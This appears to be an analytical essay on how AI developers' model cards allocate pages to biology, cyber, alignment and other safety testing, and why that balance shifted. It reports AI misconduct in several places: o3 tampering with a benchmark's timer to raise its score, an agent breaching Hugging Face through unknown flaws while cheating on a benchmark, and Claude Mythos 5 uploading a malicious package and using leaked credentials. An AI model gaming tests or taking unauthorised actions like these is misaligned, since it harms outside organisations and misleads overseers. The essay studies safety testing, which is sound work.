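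The drop in biology from nine tests to four is real, but it may exaggerate the fall in effort, because some of the human work had apparently gone into testing safeguards, which the table leaves out. Two of the tests OpenAI left out relied on human experts. In one, 46 biologists compared the models' answers with those of other experts, and in the other, seven experts used o3-mini for a week. But the safeguards section of the April card describes about a thousand hours of red teaming on biological risks. Red teamers flagged 309 unsafe conversations, and in a simulation OpenAI's new monitor missed four of them.

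### What could explain the real changes

The changes that reclassification doesn't account for have at least six possible explanations, and each predicts something different about the cards.

| Explanation | What the cards should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| Models crossed capability thresholds | Harder capability tests and more safeguard tests in that domain, soon after the crossing |
| Models saturated the old tests | Harder tests replacing easy ones within the same domain |
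| New laws | Headings and tests that match the legal categories, starting at about the time of the law |
| Automated audits became cheaper | Growth mainly in tests that AI models run and grade |
| People used models more as agents | More misalignment tests set in coding and office work, and more evidence from real use |
| Incidents | New tests resembling a particular incident, only in cards published after it |

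Thresholds explain OpenAI's move towards harder cyber tests and safeguard tests well, but they explain much less about the number of pages Anthropic gives to alignment. When Anthropic tested Opus 4, its policy required evaluations for CBRN, cyber and autonomy, and had no capability threshold for misalignment. Opus 4 had triggered stronger protections in CBRN, yet the CBRN section was three pages shorter in the Mythos Preview card than in the Opus 4 card. According to a footnote in the Mythos Preview card, even the decision to withhold that model from general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

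**Saturation** explains why developers add and drop named tests within a domain, such as Anthropic's older hacking challenges, but it doesn't explain the OpenAI pair well. OpenAI described its long-form biology questions as close to saturation in January and reported them again in April. It also kept the coding interview, on which the new models had nearly perfect scores. Of the biology tests it dropped, BioLP-Bench is the most likely to have been saturated, since o3-mini had matched the expert baseline. The two expert exercises were probably more expensive to repeat, so cost may have mattered as much as saturation.

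**Law** has affected headings more clearly than the amount of testing. OpenAI wrote its second framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code of Practice. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview covers tests for a "Frontier Compliance Framework" as well as for its own policy. Law may also explain why Google and Anthropic resumed persuasion tests, but OpenAI signed the Code and still gave persuasion no section in the GPT-5.6 card a year later. Law may have helped keep alignment testing going, but it is unlikely to have started it, because Anthropic introduced its alignment chapter in May 2025, two months before the final text of the Code.

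**Cheaper audits** directly account for nine of the 48 pages that alignment gained between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, or about a fifth. That share probably understates their importance, since an audit can cover many more scenarios without taking up more pages. OpenAI estimates that its new automated monitoring of model activity adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. The other domains' combined page count did not grow, even though many of their tests were already automatic and cheaper automation should have expanded them too.

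**The wider use of agents** fits the Mythos Preview card better. The Opus 4 card has two pages on what Anthropic called "high-agency behavior". The Mythos Preview card has 18 pages on destructive, reckless or overly aggressive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing, most of which occurred during work that a user had assigned. Before wide internal use of the model, Anthropic reviewed its alignment to guard against damage to the company's own systems, a concern that makes sense only for a model that can act on them. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

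Testing AI agents also reveals misbehaviour that testers were not looking for. While measuring o3's autonomy, METR found that the model tried to cheat in about 1% of task attempts. One task was to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer. Finding evidence of misalignment in an autonomy test gives developers a reason to test for it deliberately.

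None of the six explanations predicts that the largest block of new alignment pages, 32 in all, would be about the model's internals. Fifteen of those pages deal with aggressive actions and cover-ups, so the use of agents partly explains the choice of subject. The choice to study internals suggests a seventh explanation, that this kind of research had become practical enough to use in testing a release.

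### The Hugging Face breach

Incidents can't explain the growth up to April 2026, because the main ones didn't become public until July. They are a plausible explanation for what came afterwards.

According to OpenAI, the agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was testing the models on a cyber capabilities benchmark and had reduced their refusals for the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote that the models were trying to cheat on the benchmark and used at least three previously unknown security flaws.

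Epoch AI argues that the model's hacking ability was not a surprise, since expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already pointed to it. Equally important, the model committed what would have been a serious crime for a person, just to get a better score. A hacking incident could therefore lead to more misalignment testing. Another capability test would have confirmed what people already expected, while a propensity evaluation could show whether the next model would do the same.

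OpenAI responded by pausing much of its research computing. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving paused work into more secure environments. That priority alone could have shifted the balance of testing, at least for a few weeks.

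The GPT-6 Astra card is consistent with this. Counted by headings, its alignment and monitorability chapters are 34 pages longer than those in the GPT-5.6 card. Three of those pages come from reclassified outside tests, and the other 31 are real growth. OpenAI also revised the Astra card to explain how its honeypot test relates to the Hugging Face incident, so at least one test has a documented connection to that incident.

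Astra's cyber rating came at almost the same time, and OpenAI gives both as reasons for its new safeguards, so a reader can't use the cards to separate the two effects.

A reported reorganisation that summer could also have affected OpenAI's testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. If the reported change had weakened the testing, the framework chapters should have become shorter. Instead, the GPT-6.2 card in November had more pages on biology than the GPT-5.6 card and included new kinds of biology test.

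### Anthropic's incidents and its change of rating

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found a fourth, from January 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

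In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the test environment should never have had internet access. In September it called them misalignment, after researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 case from several points with altered evidence. The model's behaviour barely changed until they gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way to justify continuing and had been reckless about possible harm.

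The September report reclassifies the events in the July report, based on new experiments. A table that listed the July report under cyber and the September report under misalignment would seem to show two sets of incidents. It should list the events once and the later experiments separately, as misalignment tests.

Between those two publications, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the risk report as attributing the change to the disclosures about cyber evaluations. Anthropic raised the rating because it was less certain, though it thought its case for the lower rating probably still held. The change should therefore not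 count as a new test result or a finding that the models had become more dangerous.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's testing. The Mythos 5 card has the longest alignment chapter of any Anthropic card counted here, at 119 pages, but Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

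Anthropic has since added such an exercise, the kind of new test the incident explanation predicts. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

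The incidents did not lead to a longer alignment chapter, though. Alignment's share of the pages on the four compared subjects fell from 73% for Mythos 5 to 56% for Mythos 5.1, the first of these cards published after the incidents. Reclassification doesn't explain the fall, because including the short updates on alignment risk, which are in another part of both cards, hardly changes its size. Anthropic added tests in response to the incidents while cutting back its reporting of older tests.

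Incidents can also reduce testing in the domain where they happen. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found signs of internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations and also paused outside ones of unreleased models. The main cyber tests in the Mythos 5 card include work by the UK AI Security Institute, but those in the Mythos 5.1 card are all Anthropic's own. The pause may explain the difference, but so may Anthropic's refusal to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Either way, the drop in outside testing is weak evidence that Anthropic considered cyber risk less important.

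### Common errors and how to spot them

Several mistakes can produce an apparent shift between domains even when the headings stay the same.

| Error | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the denominator | The share changes but the number of pages doesn't | Opus 4's 30 alignment pages are 24% of the card, 47% of the four compared sections, and 39% if reward hacking is added to the total only |
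| Reading a longer card as more testing | Much of the extra length is outside the risk domains | The Mythos Preview card is 122 pages longer than the Opus 4 card, including 17 more pages on model welfare and a new 20-page chapter of impressions |
| Counting a test twice | The same tester appears in two places | Apollo Research's tests are in both the body and the appendix of the o3 and o4-mini card |
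| Counting table rows as tests | The number of rows changes but the tasks are much the same | OpenAI's hacking challenges fill three rows in the o3-mini card and one in the next |
| Comparing an addendum with a full card | The title or change log mentions an addendum or appendix | Opus 4.1 has two pages on CBRN, while Opus 4 has 16 |
| Adding companion documents for only one card | One total includes a document with no counterpart in the other | The separate alignment risk update for Mythos Preview |

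Counting rows can reverse a result. In the OpenAI pair, the row count for cyber tests falls from three to two, although OpenAI kept the hacking challenges and added a test on simulated networks. A good check is to write down what the model had to do in each test and merge entries that describe the same exercise.

The new network test also shows how one evaluation can inflate a page count. It has two scenarios, and neither o3 nor o4-mini could solve either one without being given part of the solution code. OpenAI's five pages on the test, which include charts of how far each model got, account for all the pages that cyber gained between the two cards. The test was a substantial addition, but the cyber section more than tripled in length while the number of tests only doubled.

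Companion documents are harder to handle because their subjects differ. Counting the evidence sections of Anthropic's risk update would raise alignment's share for Mythos Preview from 73% to about 77%. Opus 4's companion report, on the stronger protections Anthropic had activated, focused on biological risk. The comparison should either include both documents, with safeguard material separated from tests of the models, or leave both out.

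The rewrite of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Axios reported will probably cause the next major break in the headings. When the first card under the new version appears, the best way to keep the series comparable is to sort that card and the one before it under both the old and the new categories. If some tests don't fit the old categories, the count should include the lowest and highest possible shares for each domain, because a single figure would hide the break.
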